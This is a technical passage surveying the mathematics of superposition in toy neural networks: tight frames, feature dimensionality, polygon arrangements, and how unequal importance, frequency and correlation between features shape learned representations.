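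How much this supports the tight-frame description depends on what untrained vectors would give. Two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions have an average squared inner product of $1/m$. The denominator of $D_i$ is therefore about $1 + (n-1)/m$, and the sum over all $n$ features is about

$$\frac{nm}{n+m-1}.$$

For 1,024 random vectors this gives:

| Hidden dimensions $m$ | Sum of $D_i$ for random unit vectors | Share of $m$ |
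|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.8 | 99% |
| 128 | 113.9 | 89% |
| 256 | 205.0 | 80% |
| 512 | 341.6 | 67% |

Random directions already use 99% of the capacity in the narrowest networks, so a sum close to $m$ is almost no evidence that training has organized the vectors. The measured sum is evidence of this in the widest networks, where random directions would leave a third of the capacity unused. The 2022 networks were closer to the narrow end. Four hundred random unit vectors in 30 dimensions would have a sum of about 28, so the clusters at particular fractions are much better evidence of structure than the total.

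The dense-feature part of the sweep could reach full capacity without forming digons or triangles, because any linear solution with $WW^T = I$ has $D_i = |w_i|^2$, and these values sum to $m$. The result at 512 dimensions and moderate sparsity is easier to connect to these shapes, because 512 digons would hold exactly 1,024 features.

A small shortfall can also hide a lot of mixing between groups. In the proof of the capacity theorem, each $D_i$ has an upper limit, and these limits add up to $m$. Suppose a feature vector has half its squared length in a subspace where the frame operator has eigenvalue $\frac32$, as for a triangle, and half where it has eigenvalue 2, as for a digon. The ratio of its dimensionality to the limit is then

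$$\frac{1}{\frac12\left(\frac32+2\right)\cdot\frac12\left(\frac23+\frac12\right)} = \frac{48}{49}.$$

The feature belongs to neither group but loses only 2% of its possible dimensionality. The total can therefore be within 2% of $m$ even if every feature straddles two groups.

Ivanov and colleagues tested this more directly. For each of the 3.3 million feature vectors in the sweep, they measured how its squared length was distributed among the eigenspaces of the frame operator. They also checked whether dimensionality rose in proportion to squared length within a group, with slope $1/\lambda$, as the theorem requires. On both tests, the fit was better for denser features. For very sparse features, a few vectors were spread across many eigenspaces. The tight-frame description is therefore least accurate for very sparse features, where superposition can benefit a network most.

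### Which polygons training reaches

With two hidden dimensions, every feature vector can be drawn on a page, but Elhage and colleagues found optimization much harder than in three dimensions. They trained each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. A likely reason for the difficulty is that two vectors in a plane can change places around the origin only by passing through the same direction, where they interfere most. In three dimensions, one can go around the other.

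Keeping the best of several runs is a sensible way to look for the arrangement with the lowest loss. It can show that a pentagon has lower loss than the other solutions found, but it doesn't show how often training reaches the pentagon, and a better arrangement may exist that no run reached. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the 2022 diagrams of when features share a dimension, which record the solutions training reached.

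Chen and colleagues examined the complete training paths for six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active on each input. They identified 18 families of critical points, each defined by a polygon's number of corners and the signs of the biases. In one set of experiments, they started from a square with a little noise added so that training would pass through several critical points. They used 1,000 training examples and stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. In another set, they trained 400 networks from more varied starting points.

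The loss in both sets stayed flat for long periods at values that matched the known critical points, then fell quickly to the next such value. One common path went from a square to a pentagon. The networks never went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has the lower loss.

Suppose five features form a pentagon, and a sixth has a short vector and a sufficiently negative bias. The sixth feature's readout before the ReLU is then negative for every input, so its output is always zero. A small change to its vector or bias leaves every output unchanged, so the gradient with respect to both is zero and training does not push the model to store the feature.

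The other possibility is a positive bias, which makes the network output the sixth feature's average value, $\frac1{12}$. This lowers the pentagon's loss from 0.0687 to 0.0618, and the readout can now respond to changes in the sixth feature's vector, $w$. But $w$ also picks up interference from the five corners. To leading order, this interference raises the total error by $1.14|w|^2$, while the better readout lowers it by only $0.58|w|^2$, so training shrinks $w$ back to zero. To reach the hexagon, the network would have to move the five corners apart before the sixth feature could reduce the loss.

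Chen and colleagues also studied a process without training steps. They sampled weights from a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given a prior and a set of training examples. For $T$ examples, singular learning theory predicts that the posterior favors the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

$$TL + \lambda\log T + \text{constant},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ measures how complex the solution is. A lower $\lambda$ means that more combinations of weights give nearly the same loss. For the pentagon $\lambda = 7$ and for the hexagon $\lambda = 8.5$. The difference is half of three, because the hexagon fixes the two coordinates and the bias of one more feature.

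With few examples, the posterior favors the pentagon because the pentagon has lower complexity. The hexagon has lower loss, and this advantage grows in proportion to the number of examples $T$, so the posterior eventually favors the hexagon. The formula predicts a switch at about 600 examples, and the sampled weights switched between 600 and 700. The posterior can move from pentagons to hexagons even though the training runs did not, because gradient descent needs a path between the two regions and the posterior does not.

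Neubauer and Assis, in *toy models of superposition 2*, tested how much the starting point matters at ten sparsities, including the limit of one active feature. At each sparsity, they ran 200 networks from a hexagon and 200 from a randomly perturbed square, again with six features and two dimensions. At sparsities of 0.964 or higher, the solutions with the lowest loss were hexagons, but runs that started from squares seldom reached one. Hexagons appeared more often in a few extra runs with a larger step size. Features that started with a short vector and a large negative bias usually stayed dropped, and they were the main reason for the higher average loss from random starts.

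The best polygon also changed with sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.938, it was a pentagon with one axis of symmetry, while at 0.811 various four-cornered shapes were best. At 0.892, both pentagons and four-cornered shapes occurred, and the difference between their losses was smaller than the variation between runs.

These runs used only the feature values 0 and 1, which changes the best hexagon. Its vectors now have length $\sqrt2$ and its biases are $-1$. A single active feature then has a readout of $2 - 1 = 1$, and each neighbour has $1 - 1 = 0$, so there is no error. With values uniform on $[0,1]$, the same hexagon would have a loss of 1.5 on the scale used earlier, compared with 0.87 for the one Chen and colleagues analyzed.

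Changing the loss has an even larger effect. The short investigation *alternative models of superposition* used a loss that counts errors only on active features, and fitted dozens of features into two dimensions. When only one feature is active, this loss places no limit on how many vectors can fit, because it does not penalize false signals on inactive features. The small number of corners in the standard model therefore comes from penalizing those signals.

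### Polygons made of training examples

All the 2022 networks were trained on an unlimited supply of fresh inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues instead trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of $T$ examples. They used 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and rescaled every input to have length 1. Most of their networks had two hidden dimensions.

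When Henighan and colleagues trained on few examples, the feature vectors were scattered irregularly, but the hidden states of the training examples formed regular polygons with $T$ corners. They applied the formula for $D_i$ to these hidden states and found that each example had a dimensionality of $2/T$, the value for a regular polygon.

Sparse inputs with many possible features rarely share an active one, so the examples in a small training set are almost perpendicular to one another. The network can then treat each example as a single feature that is either present or absent, and never has to decode two at once. In principle, it can represent any number of examples this way if each has a distinct direction, because a suitable bias can separate the intended readout from its neighbours, but numerical precision limits the number in practice.

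With thousands of examples, the networks switched to storing features. Five features formed a pentagon, and the other 9,995 had very short vectors. The pentagon's features had dimensionalities noticeably below $\frac25$. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the short vectors, whose small contributions to the denominator of $D_i$ add up. An almost perfect shape can therefore have dimensionalities that differ from the expected fraction. The pentagon also has fewer corners than the seven favored by the one-active calculation. Weight decay, which penalizes long vectors, may have contributed to this, along with the difficulty of adding corners.

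Between these two regimes the arrangements were hard to interpret, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell. Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main pattern. Jermyn's networks switched to representing features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither group could explain the difference. The switch point changed with sparsity but not with weight decay. In two dimensions, the switch happened once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set.

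Jermyn then repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000. The network represented that example at one corner of the pentagon and four features at the others. A regular polygon in a trained network is therefore evidence that the network has stored something evenly, but the corners can be features, memorized inputs or both.

Henighan and colleagues needed 50,000 updates, each using the entire training set, to get clean results in two dimensions. With more than three hidden dimensions, training was much less sensitive to the number of updates and the batch size, so the trouble with pentagons and hexagons may be worse in two dimensions than in higher ones.

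### Larger networks

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied networks with up to 8,192 identical features and found no small shapes. They used the same input distribution as Elhage and colleagues but let the readout matrix differ from the one that encodes the features. They examined the product $M$ of these two matrices instead of the Gram matrix. The entry $M_{ij}$ gives the effect of feature $j$ on the readout of feature $i$.

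In one network with 512 features and $p = 0.045$, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29 and the biases all close to $-0.18$, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The other entries were much smaller, averaged roughly zero and looked like noise. As the networks grew, these statistics became more similar across features, over the full range of sparsities and widths tested.

To check that no few features dominated the interference, Cowsik and colleagues computed

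$$\Lambda = \max_i \frac{\sum_{j\neq i}|M_{ij}|^3}{\left(\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}^2\right)^{3/2}}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the interference with feature $i$ comes from one other feature, as in a digon, however many other digons the network contains. It is 0.71 for a triangle and 0.61 for a pentagon, and would be about 0.02 for 8,192 random entries. In the trained networks, $\Lambda$ fell towards zero as the networks got larger, which is incompatible with small perpendicular groups. This fall also means that the total interference from many active features approaches a Gaussian distribution.

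The loss then depends on only three numbers: the common diagonal entry, the common bias and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the interference relative to the signal. The first two can take any value, but $\sigma$ has a lower limit. If $v = \frac p3 - \frac{p^2}4$ is the variance of one feature, then

$$\sigma^2 \ge v\left(\frac nm - 1\right).$$

Equality requires $M$ to be symmetric, with rank $m$ and equal nonzero eigenvalues, so it must be a multiple of the Gram matrix of a tight frame. The frame condition therefore still holds in large networks, although the polytopes do not appear.

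Cowsik and colleagues built weights without training and confirmed that the remaining details hardly matter. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of entries $\pm1$ with perpendicular rows, and kept $m$ of its columns. The $n$ rows of the resulting matrix, divided by $\sqrt m$, are unit vectors that form a tight frame. Their inner products form a repeating pattern, resembling a Persian rug, that the trained networks lack. After they tuned the diagonal and the bias numerically, the loss still closely matched that of the trained networks.

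*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in trained toy models, the overlaps between feature vectors mostly varied less than those between random vectors, especially when features had similar frequencies. The paper compares the trained vectors to ETFs, although their overlaps lack the exact equality that an ETF requires.

Sparsity partly explains the difference from the 2022 results. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, thirty digons leave an average squared error of about 0.0028 per feature at $p = 0.01$. If the Gaussian approximation holds at that size, a noise-like tight frame would leave about 0.0014, because it stores every feature while the digons drop 340. The two errors are almost equal near $p = 0.05$, and at $p = 0.2$ the digons have the lower error, 0.049 compared with 0.052. Small shapes therefore do better at moderate sparsity, but not when features are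 both very sparse and far more numerous than dimensions.

Sparsity is only part of the explanation. With exactly two features per dimension and $p = 0.05$, digons store every feature with an error of 0.0004 per feature. The best noise-like solution has the same $\sigma$ but an error of about 0.0019, more than four times as high, because its interference is neither rare nor always negative. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that their networks learn the best solution among those with the statistical symmetry they observed. Digons lie outside that class because their interference is not Gaussian.

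These errors per feature do not depend on the size of the network, since adding more digons does not affect the existing ones. If large networks with two features per dimension also look like noise, as the measurements of $\Lambda$ suggest, training has failed to find a much better arrangement. This may be because random starting vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so no pair starts much closer to forming a digon than any other.

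## Calculations and experiments with features of unequal importance or frequency

Features in real networks probably differ in importance and frequency. Elhage and colleagues expected these differences to distort the regular shapes, but wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory of how. The simplest case can be solved by hand.

### Two features on a line

Suppose two features share one hidden dimension. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. Each is active with probability $p$, with values uniform on $[0,1]$, and the network has no bias. It has three natural options:

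- With $W = [1, 0]$, it stores the first feature and drops the second. The average of $x^2$ over active values is $\frac13$, so the loss is $pI/3$.
- With $W = [0, 1]$, it drops the first feature, and the loss is $p/3$.
- With $W = [1, -1]$, it stores both as a digon. Errors occur only when both features are active. Each readout is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is $\frac16$, so the loss is $p^2(1+I)/6$.

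The digon has the lowest loss when

$$p < \frac{2\min(1, I)}{1+I}.$$

The threshold is 0.18 for both $I = 0.1$ and $I = 10$, because only the ratio of the importances matters. At $p = 0.5$, the digon is best as long as neither feature is more than three times as important as the other. At $p = 0.05$, the limit is a factor of 39, so sparse features can share a dimension even when their importances are very unequal.

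These thresholds shift a little if the network has a bias or the vectors can change length. A bias lets the network output the average value of a dropped feature, which reduces the loss from dropping it. The threshold then falls to $4a/(2+5a)$, where $a$ is the smaller importance divided by the larger, or 0.16 for $a = 0.1$. Without a bias, letting the vectors change length raises the threshold for $I = 0.1$ to about 0.21. At that threshold, the vectors in the best digon have lengths of about 1.03 for the more important feature and 0.62 for the other.

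Frequency works differently from importance. If the features have separate activation probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, dropping the second costs $p_2 I/3$ and the digon costs $p_1 p_2(1+I)/6$. Both are proportional to $p_2$, so the digon is better than dropping the second feature whenever

$$p_1 < \frac{2I}{1+I}.$$

The frequency of the second feature cancels out because a rare feature is less valuable to store but also collides with its partner less often. Only the partner's frequency matters, and if the two features are equally important, the condition is $p_1 < 1$.

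### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues tested the two-feature case by training networks over a grid of settings. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the sparsity of both features together. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then recorded whether the second feature was dropped, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself.

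The resulting map had three regions with fairly sharp boundaries, similar to the map they calculated from the three options above. At a boundary, the best arrangement changes abruptly. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, and the lowest achievable loss has a kink there. For $I < 1$, the slope of that loss as a function of $p$ falls from $2I/3$ to $I/3$ where the best arrangement changes from the digon to a dropped feature.

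In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact expected loss of the model without a bias for every choice of the two weights. He found that the best weights can differ noticeably from the three simple options and can change smoothly with sparsity. He used this to explain why the trained map is blurry around the point where the three regions meet. In some settings the loss had two minima, and training could miss the better one because it could be reached from a much smaller range of starting points.

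McGrath called the solution in which both weights are close to $1/\sqrt2$ a "confused feature". For equally important features, its expected loss is the variance of one feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is lower than the loss of a digon with unit-length vectors when $p$ exceeds $\frac47$, or about 0.57. If the model has a bias, dropping one feature gives the same loss as the confused feature at every $p$, so the confused feature has no advantage in the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained.

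### One extra feature or several

Elhage and colleagues made a second map for three features in two dimensions, two of them with importance 1 and an extra one with importance $I$. Their calculated version compared four arrangements. With unit lengths and no bias, the losses are:

| Arrangement of the three features | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | $pI/3$ |
| Drop one ordinary feature | $p/3$ |
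| Extra feature opposite an ordinary one | $p^2(1+I)/6$ |
| Ordinary features opposite each other, extra feature alone | $p^2/3$ |

When $I$ is below 1, either the first or the third row is lowest, and the boundary between them is the same as on a line. When $I$ is above 1, the fourth row is always lowest. The extra feature then has a dimension to itself and the two ordinary features share the other, so the network does not have to drop any feature.

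The comparison leaves out the equilateral triangle. For sparse features, its loss is about $p^2(2+I)/8$, which is higher than the lowest loss of the four for every value of $I$.

Scherlis and colleagues trained the same kind of network on six features and varied the importance of one of them. In three dimensions, that feature could stay in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen when there was only one more feature than dimensions.

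The limit on how many vectors can avoid positive overlaps explains the difference. In three dimensions, six features can form three digons. If the important feature has its own dimension, the other five have to fit into a plane, where at most four can avoid positive overlaps. This adds an error proportional to $p$. Keeping the important feature in a digon adds an error of about $p^2V/6$, where $V$ is its importance, so sharing can remain better until $V$ is of order $1/p$. In five dimensions, the other five features have four dimensions left and need only one digon, so the important feature can have its own dimension with little extra error.

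A similar calculation explains the order in which features enter superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. As sparsity increased, the less important stored features began to share dimensions first, initially as digons, and the most important ones followed. With a bias, placing the sixth feature opposite the fifth lowers the loss once $p$ is below 0.51, while placing the tenth opposite the first does so only below 0.07. The calculation covers only digons, although the trained networks formed other shapes at higher sparsity. Networks with 80 features, 20 dimensions and a slower decline in importance showed much the same pattern.

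### A pentagon with one unusual feature

Elhage and colleagues also studied how a shape changes when one feature differs from the rest. They trained networks to store five equally important features in two dimensions. When all five had an activation probability of 0.05, the vectors formed a regular pentagon. They then varied the activation probability of one feature.

When one of the five features in a pentagon was more common than the others, the other four vectors moved away from it. When it was rarer, they moved towards it. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon was replaced by two digons formed by the four common features, and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero.

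A feature's own rarity matters here, but not in the two-feature calculation, because a digon has no positive overlaps, while a fifth feature in a plane must have some. Making room for the fifth feature also pushes some of the common features closer together. The extra interference among them raises the loss in proportion to their frequency. If the fifth feature has frequency $q$, storing it lowers the loss by at most $q/3$. When $q$ is small enough, this reduction is smaller than the increase, so the two digons have the lower loss.

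The change from pentagon to digons is first-order. Training in two dimensions often reached suboptimal solutions, which made it possible to measure the loss of each arrangement even where the other was better. The two loss curves crossed at the transition, as expected if the network jumps from one arrangement to the other.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that, at least in some cases, unequal features produce a distorted version of a regular shape until a different shape becomes better. The experiment supports this for one small shape in which one feature differs from the rest. It doesn't show whether the same is true when every feature has a different frequency.

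### Vectors with prescribed lengths

Frame theory has its own version of inequality among features, in which the vectors have different lengths that are fixed in advance. Casazza, Fickus and colleagues (2003), in *Physical laws governing finite tight frames*, treated frame vectors as objects that repel one another, by analogy with Coulomb's law. They derived a condition that every tight frame must satisfy, known as the fundamental frame inequality:

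$$\max_i |w_i|^2 \le \frac1m\sum_j |w_j|^2.$$

The condition follows from the definition of a tight frame. If the frame operator is $\lambda$ times the identity, taking the trace shows that $\lambda$ equals the right-hand side. The sum of $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ over all $j$ is then $\lambda|w_i|^2$. This sum includes the term $|w_i|^4$, so $|w_i|^2$ cannot exceed $\lambda$. Equivalently, no feature's dimensionality can exceed 1.

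The converse also holds. *Frames of translates with prescribed fine structure in shift invariant spaces* (2015) notes that the inequality determines which lengths the vectors of a tight frame can have in finite dimensions. This is equivalent to the theorem by Scherlis and colleagues that any list of dimensionalities adding up to $m$ is possible, since $D_i = |w_i|^2/\lambda$ in a tight frame.

Four vectors in a plane with squared lengths 2, 1, 1 and 1 can form a tight frame, because the largest squared length, 2, does not exceed half their sum, 2.5. For example, the long vector can be at 0 degrees and the unit vectors at 60, 90 and 120 degrees. The long vector then has dimensionality 0.8, and each unit vector has 0.4.

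If the squared lengths are 4, 1, 1 and 1, no tight frame exists in two dimensions, because 4 is more than half the total, 3.5. The frame potential is the sum of all squared inner products, including those of each vector with itself. *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) gives a lower bound on it that only tight frames reach, the square of the total squared length, divided by the dimension $m$, which here is $7^2/2 = 24.5$. Because of the long vector, the larger eigenvalue of the frame operator is at least 4. The two eigenvalues sum to 7, so the frame potential is at least $4^2 + 3^2 = 25$. It equals 25 only when the other three vectors all lie on the line perpendicular to the long one.

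The same result appears in radio engineering. In code-division multiple access (CDMA), many users transmit at once and the receiver separates them by their code sequences. *The Size of Optimal Sequence Sets for Synchronous CDMA Systems* calls a user oversized if its power is too large relative to that of the others. The best design gives each oversized user a sequence that does not interfere with anyone else's. *Spreading Code and Widely-Linear Receiver Design* (2009) explains that the remaining users then share the subspace perpendicular to those sequences. With an ordinary linear receiver, there are always fewer oversized users than dimensions.

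This closely resembles an important feature receiving a dedicated dimension in the toy model, but the cause is different. Frame theory takes the lengths as given, whereas the toy model learns them, and a stored feature usually has a length near 1 whether its importance is 1 or 100. If all stored features have the same length, the fundamental frame inequality always holds, so frame theory does not explain why any of them would have its own dimension. In the toy model, important features get their own dimensions because of the weights in the loss.

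The toy model can also drop features. In the example with squared lengths 4, 1, 1 and 1, frame theory requires all three short vectors to stay on one line, so at least two of them point the same way and no decoder can distinguish those two features. A ReLU network could keep two of them as a digon and shrink the third to zero.

The frame potential is easier to minimize than the ReLU loss. *Frame completions with prescribed norms* (2016) recounts a proof that, for prescribed lengths, every local minimum of the frame potential is a global minimum. The ReLU loss has no such guarantee, and training can stop at local minima, as the suboptimal pentagons and digons in the perturbed-pentagon experiment show.

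### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues studied unequal importance by treating capacity, their name for feature dimensionality, as a total of $m$ to divide among the features. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss would fall if that feature received slightly more capacity. If two features share dimensions and one has a higher marginal benefit, moving some capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore have the same marginal benefit. Features with their own dimension can have a higher marginal benefit, and dropped features can have a lower one.

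The argument requires that extra capacity never increases the loss and that some set of vectors exists for every allowed division of the budget. It does not say what the marginal benefits are. To calculate them, Scherlis and colleagues used a model that squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU. Its target is a single number,

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and its output is $|Wx|^2 + b$. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

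With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(|w_i|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. It measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. The first sum penalizes vectors whose squared length differs from the feature's importance. The second is the total squared overlap, so it penalizes positive and negative interference equally.

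In this model, importance does act as a prescribed squared length. As $\kappa$ grows, the first sum pushes $|w_i|^2$ towards $v_i$, leaving the frame-theory problem of minimizing overlap for given lengths. Suppose one feature has importance $V$ and the other $n-1$ have importance 1. Scherlis and colleagues found that, for very large $\kappa$, the unusual feature gets its own dimension when $V$ reaches $(n-1)/(m-1)$, the value above which the fundamental frame inequality fails.

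### The kurtosis threshold

For lower kurtosis, the model can trade accuracy in the lengths for less overlap. The overlap of feature $i$ with the others adds up to $|w_i|^4/D_i - |w_i|^4$, so the loss can be written in terms of lengths and dimensionalities alone. Choosing the best length for a given $D_i$ leads to a marginal benefit of

$$2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)D_i + 2}\right)^2.$$

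If $\kappa$ is above 3, the denominator grows with $D_i$, so each additional increment of capacity reduces the loss by less than the last. Spreading capacity over several features is then worthwhile if their importances are close enough. If $\kappa$ is below 3, each increment reduces the loss by more than the last, and the best solution gives the $m$ most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. If $\kappa$ is exactly 3, the marginal benefit is constant, so for equally important features every division of the full budget gives the same loss.

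Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are uniform on an interval centered on zero, then $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, which is above 3 when $p$ is below 0.6.

At $p = 0.05$, the kurtosis is 36. For six features in three dimensions, the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues then imply that the unusual feature is dropped if $V$ is below about 0.09 and has its own dimension if $V$ is above about 2.3. Its dimensionality changes continuously between these values and passes through $\frac12$ at $V = 1$. Dropping a feature in this model increases the loss in proportion to $v_i^2$, so $V = 2.3$ corresponds to a factor of about 5 in the toy model's importance. The ReLU model can keep such a feature in a digon even when its importance is higher, of order $1/p$.

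Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold of 3 to other models, because it depends on this loss and on features having mean zero. The toy model's features have a positive mean, and its ReLU makes use of the fact that they are never negative. More generally, features share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns, which sparse features tend to produce.

### One large block or many small shapes

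At the optimum of the quadratic model, the ratio $|w_i|^2/D_i$ is the same for all features that share dimensions. A single tight frame has this same relation between length and dimensionality, so one large block can hold all of these features. Splitting them into small blocks would also require the dimensionalities in each block to add up to a whole number, which rarely happens when features have unequal importance.

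Small blocks have an advantage in the ReLU model. Features with the same length in a single tight frame have the same dimensionality. If a network uses all its capacity and all its stored features have lengths near 1, it can only give them different amounts of capacity by putting them in different blocks. For example, one feature might have its own dimension while others form digons with dimensionality $\frac12$. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that a single large block would constrain the lengths too much for the ReLU model, whereas small blocks can be scaled separately.

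The two models also respond differently to gradual changes. In a single tight frame, lengthening one vector increases its dimensionality and makes it more nearly perpendicular to the others. In the plane example, as the squared length of the long vector grows from 2 to 3, the three unit vectors can turn continuously toward the line perpendicular to it, and at 3 the long vector has a dimension to itself. In the ReLU model, by contrast, Scherlis and colleagues found that a feature's dimensionality stayed close to $\frac12$ over a large range of importance and sparsity.

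They also trained their own model with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother function, in place of squaring. The phase diagram kept the same general shape, with an abrupt change between dropped and dedicated features at mild sparsity and a gradual one for sparser features. The activation function alone therefore does not explain the digons. The tasks also differ, since the quadratic model adds everything up into a single output, while the toy model has to reconstruct every feature separately.

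### Many different frequencies

In natural data, a few features are very common and many are rare. For equally important features with unit-length vectors and no bias, the digon calculation gives each digon an expected loss of $p_ip_j/3$, so the total depends on which features share a line. The predicted total is lowest when the most common feature is opposite the rarest, the second most common opposite the second rarest, and so on.

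When features differ in frequency, the way they are paired can greatly change the loss. Suppose 60 features form 30 digons, and the $i$-th most common feature is $1/i$ times as common as the first. Pairing common features with rare ones gives about one-ninth of the loss that results from pairing each feature with its neighbour in the ranking. If the features differ only in importance, the pairing doesn't matter, because the total loss from the digons is always $p^2/6$ times the sum of the importances.

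In an appendix, Ivanov and colleagues briefly test mixed frequencies, using 1,024 features and 256 dimensions, with sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9. They report that dimensionality was again proportional to squared length among features in the same eigenspace of the frame operator, as in their runs with identical features. The capacity theorem predicts this for any network close to full capacity, because it makes no assumption about frequency or importance. The result does not show that the features formed polygons or other regular shapes. The test also did not include very sparse features, for which the relation was weakest in the runs with identical features. Its rarest features were active on one input in ten.

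Ivanov and colleagues' explanation of why regular shapes survive training depends on the features being identical. If exchanging the corners of a regular shape leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has the same symmetry as the shape's Gram matrix, and they show that training then does not move features between eigenspaces. Making the feature at one corner of a pentagon rarer removes most of that symmetry, leaving only the reflection through that corner. If every feature has a different frequency, no symmetry remains. Even so, the vectors of frequent features in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* resembled an equiangular tight frame (ETF).

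## Experiments with correlated features

The features in the experiments so far were independent, so two of them were active together only by chance. Keeping overlaps small or negative makes sense for independent features, but it can be a mistake when features are correlated. Suppose two features share one hidden dimension and always have the same value $x$. If both have the vector $1/\sqrt2$, the hidden state is $\sqrt2\,x$ and each readout is $x$. In a digon, their vectors would cancel, so the hidden state and both readouts would be zero for every input.

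None of the packing criteria favors the arrangement that works, in which the two vectors point the same way. This is the worst possible spherical code, while the digon, in which they point opposite ways, is the best. The other criteria don't distinguish the two arrangements, since both have coherence 1, give each feature a dimensionality of $\frac12$, and use the full capacity of the line.

The criteria fail because they look only at the Gram matrix $G$, while the error also depends on which inputs occur. Shi and colleagues give the formula for a linear readout. For features with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected squared error of the tied readout is

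$$\mathrm{tr}\big((G-I)\,\Sigma\,(G-I)\big).$$

For uncorrelated features with equal variance, this reduces to the earlier result based on total overlap. For two features that are always equal, every entry of $\Sigma$ is the same, so setting every entry of $G$ to $\frac12$ gives $(G-I)\Sigma = 0$.

Most correlated features are not always equal. Suppose each of the two features is active with probability $p$, both are active with probability $q$, and the active values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. With unit lengths and no bias, the digon has an expected loss of $q/3$. The shared direction has a loss of $p/3 - q/4$, so it is better when

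$$\frac qp > \frac47.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. For independent features, $q = p^2$, which gives $p > \frac47$, the same threshold as for McGrath's "confused feature". With correlated features, sharing a direction can help at any sparsity.

### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues tested two kinds of dependence between features. In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether the features are all zero or all active, and the active values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Their motivating examples were fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals, and corners, windows and doors in pictures of buildings. In an anticorrelated set, all the features are zero with probability $S$, and otherwise exactly one, chosen at random, is active.

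The first experiments used networks with two hidden dimensions and two correlated pairs of features. The networks placed the two members of each pair at right angles. The four vectors form a square, so each digon contains one feature from each pair. Its members collide only when both pairs are active, which gives a total loss of $2p^2/3$. If each feature were opposite its own partner, every activation would cause a collision, and the loss would be $2p/3$, which is 20 times as high at $p = 0.05$.

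With two anticorrelated pairs of features, the networks represented each pair as a digon. The two features in a pair are never active together, so the network decodes every possible input exactly, however common the features are. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports the same arrangement for anticorrelated features that were active on about half of all inputs. A digon only needs its two features to be rarely active together, which anticorrelation can ensure without sparsity. The paper describes the result as perhaps a little surprising, because superposition normally needs sparse features.

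The square has the same Gram matrix in both experiments, apart from the order of the features. Packing theory can be used to identify the square, but not to determine which feature goes at which corner, because all the corners are equivalent. Correlation between the features determines their placement, which makes the outcome of training more repeatable.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how correlations between inputs affect the arrangement of classes in small linear classifiers with seven classes and two hidden dimensions. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes at different angles. When the inputs for pairs of classes were active together, the paired classes were at right angles, but the rest of the arrangement still varied.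 When each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a cycle, almost every network placed the classes in that cyclic order.

Stevinson and colleagues also designed small input changes that made one network misclassify, then tested them on another. Two networks whose vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection are vulnerable to the same changes, so the success rate on the second network indirectly measures how similar the arrangements are. The rate was 5% for uncorrelated inputs, 33% for paired inputs and 98% for cyclic ones.

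### Side by side, then merged

Elhage and colleagues found that the networks placed correlated features at right angles where possible. Three correlated pairs do not fit into a plane this way without positive interference between pairs, so the networks instead placed the two members of each pair side by side, as neighbouring corners of a hexagon. When even this left too little room, the networks merged the members of a pair into one direction.

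Interference between partners tended to be positive, whereas interference between independent features tends to be negative. This difference is due to the bias. In a hexagon, neighbouring unit vectors have an inner product of $\frac12$. Whenever a feature is active, its partner is too, and adds $\frac14$ on average to the feature's readout. A bias of $-\frac14$ removes this average, and the ReLU keeps the readout at zero when the pair is inactive. Correcting for negative interference would require a positive bias, which would make the output nonzero on every empty input.

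For a merged pair of features with values $a$ and $b$, the network stores only their sum and loses the difference $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The scaled sum $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ is the pair's first principal component, the combination that varies most. For sparse features it contains about seven-eighths of the pair's variance.

If only one pair is active, the hexagon with a bias of $-\frac14$ has an expected squared error of $\frac1{24}$, and three merged pairs at 120 degrees have twice that error, $\frac1{12}$. If two pairs are active, the merged pairs have the lower error. Opposite corners of the hexagon belong to different pairs and now cancel each other, whereas the merged directions are only 120 degrees apart, so less of the signal is lost. Networks should therefore merge pairs as the inputs become denser.

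Elhage and colleagues observed this when they varied the probability that a pair is active:

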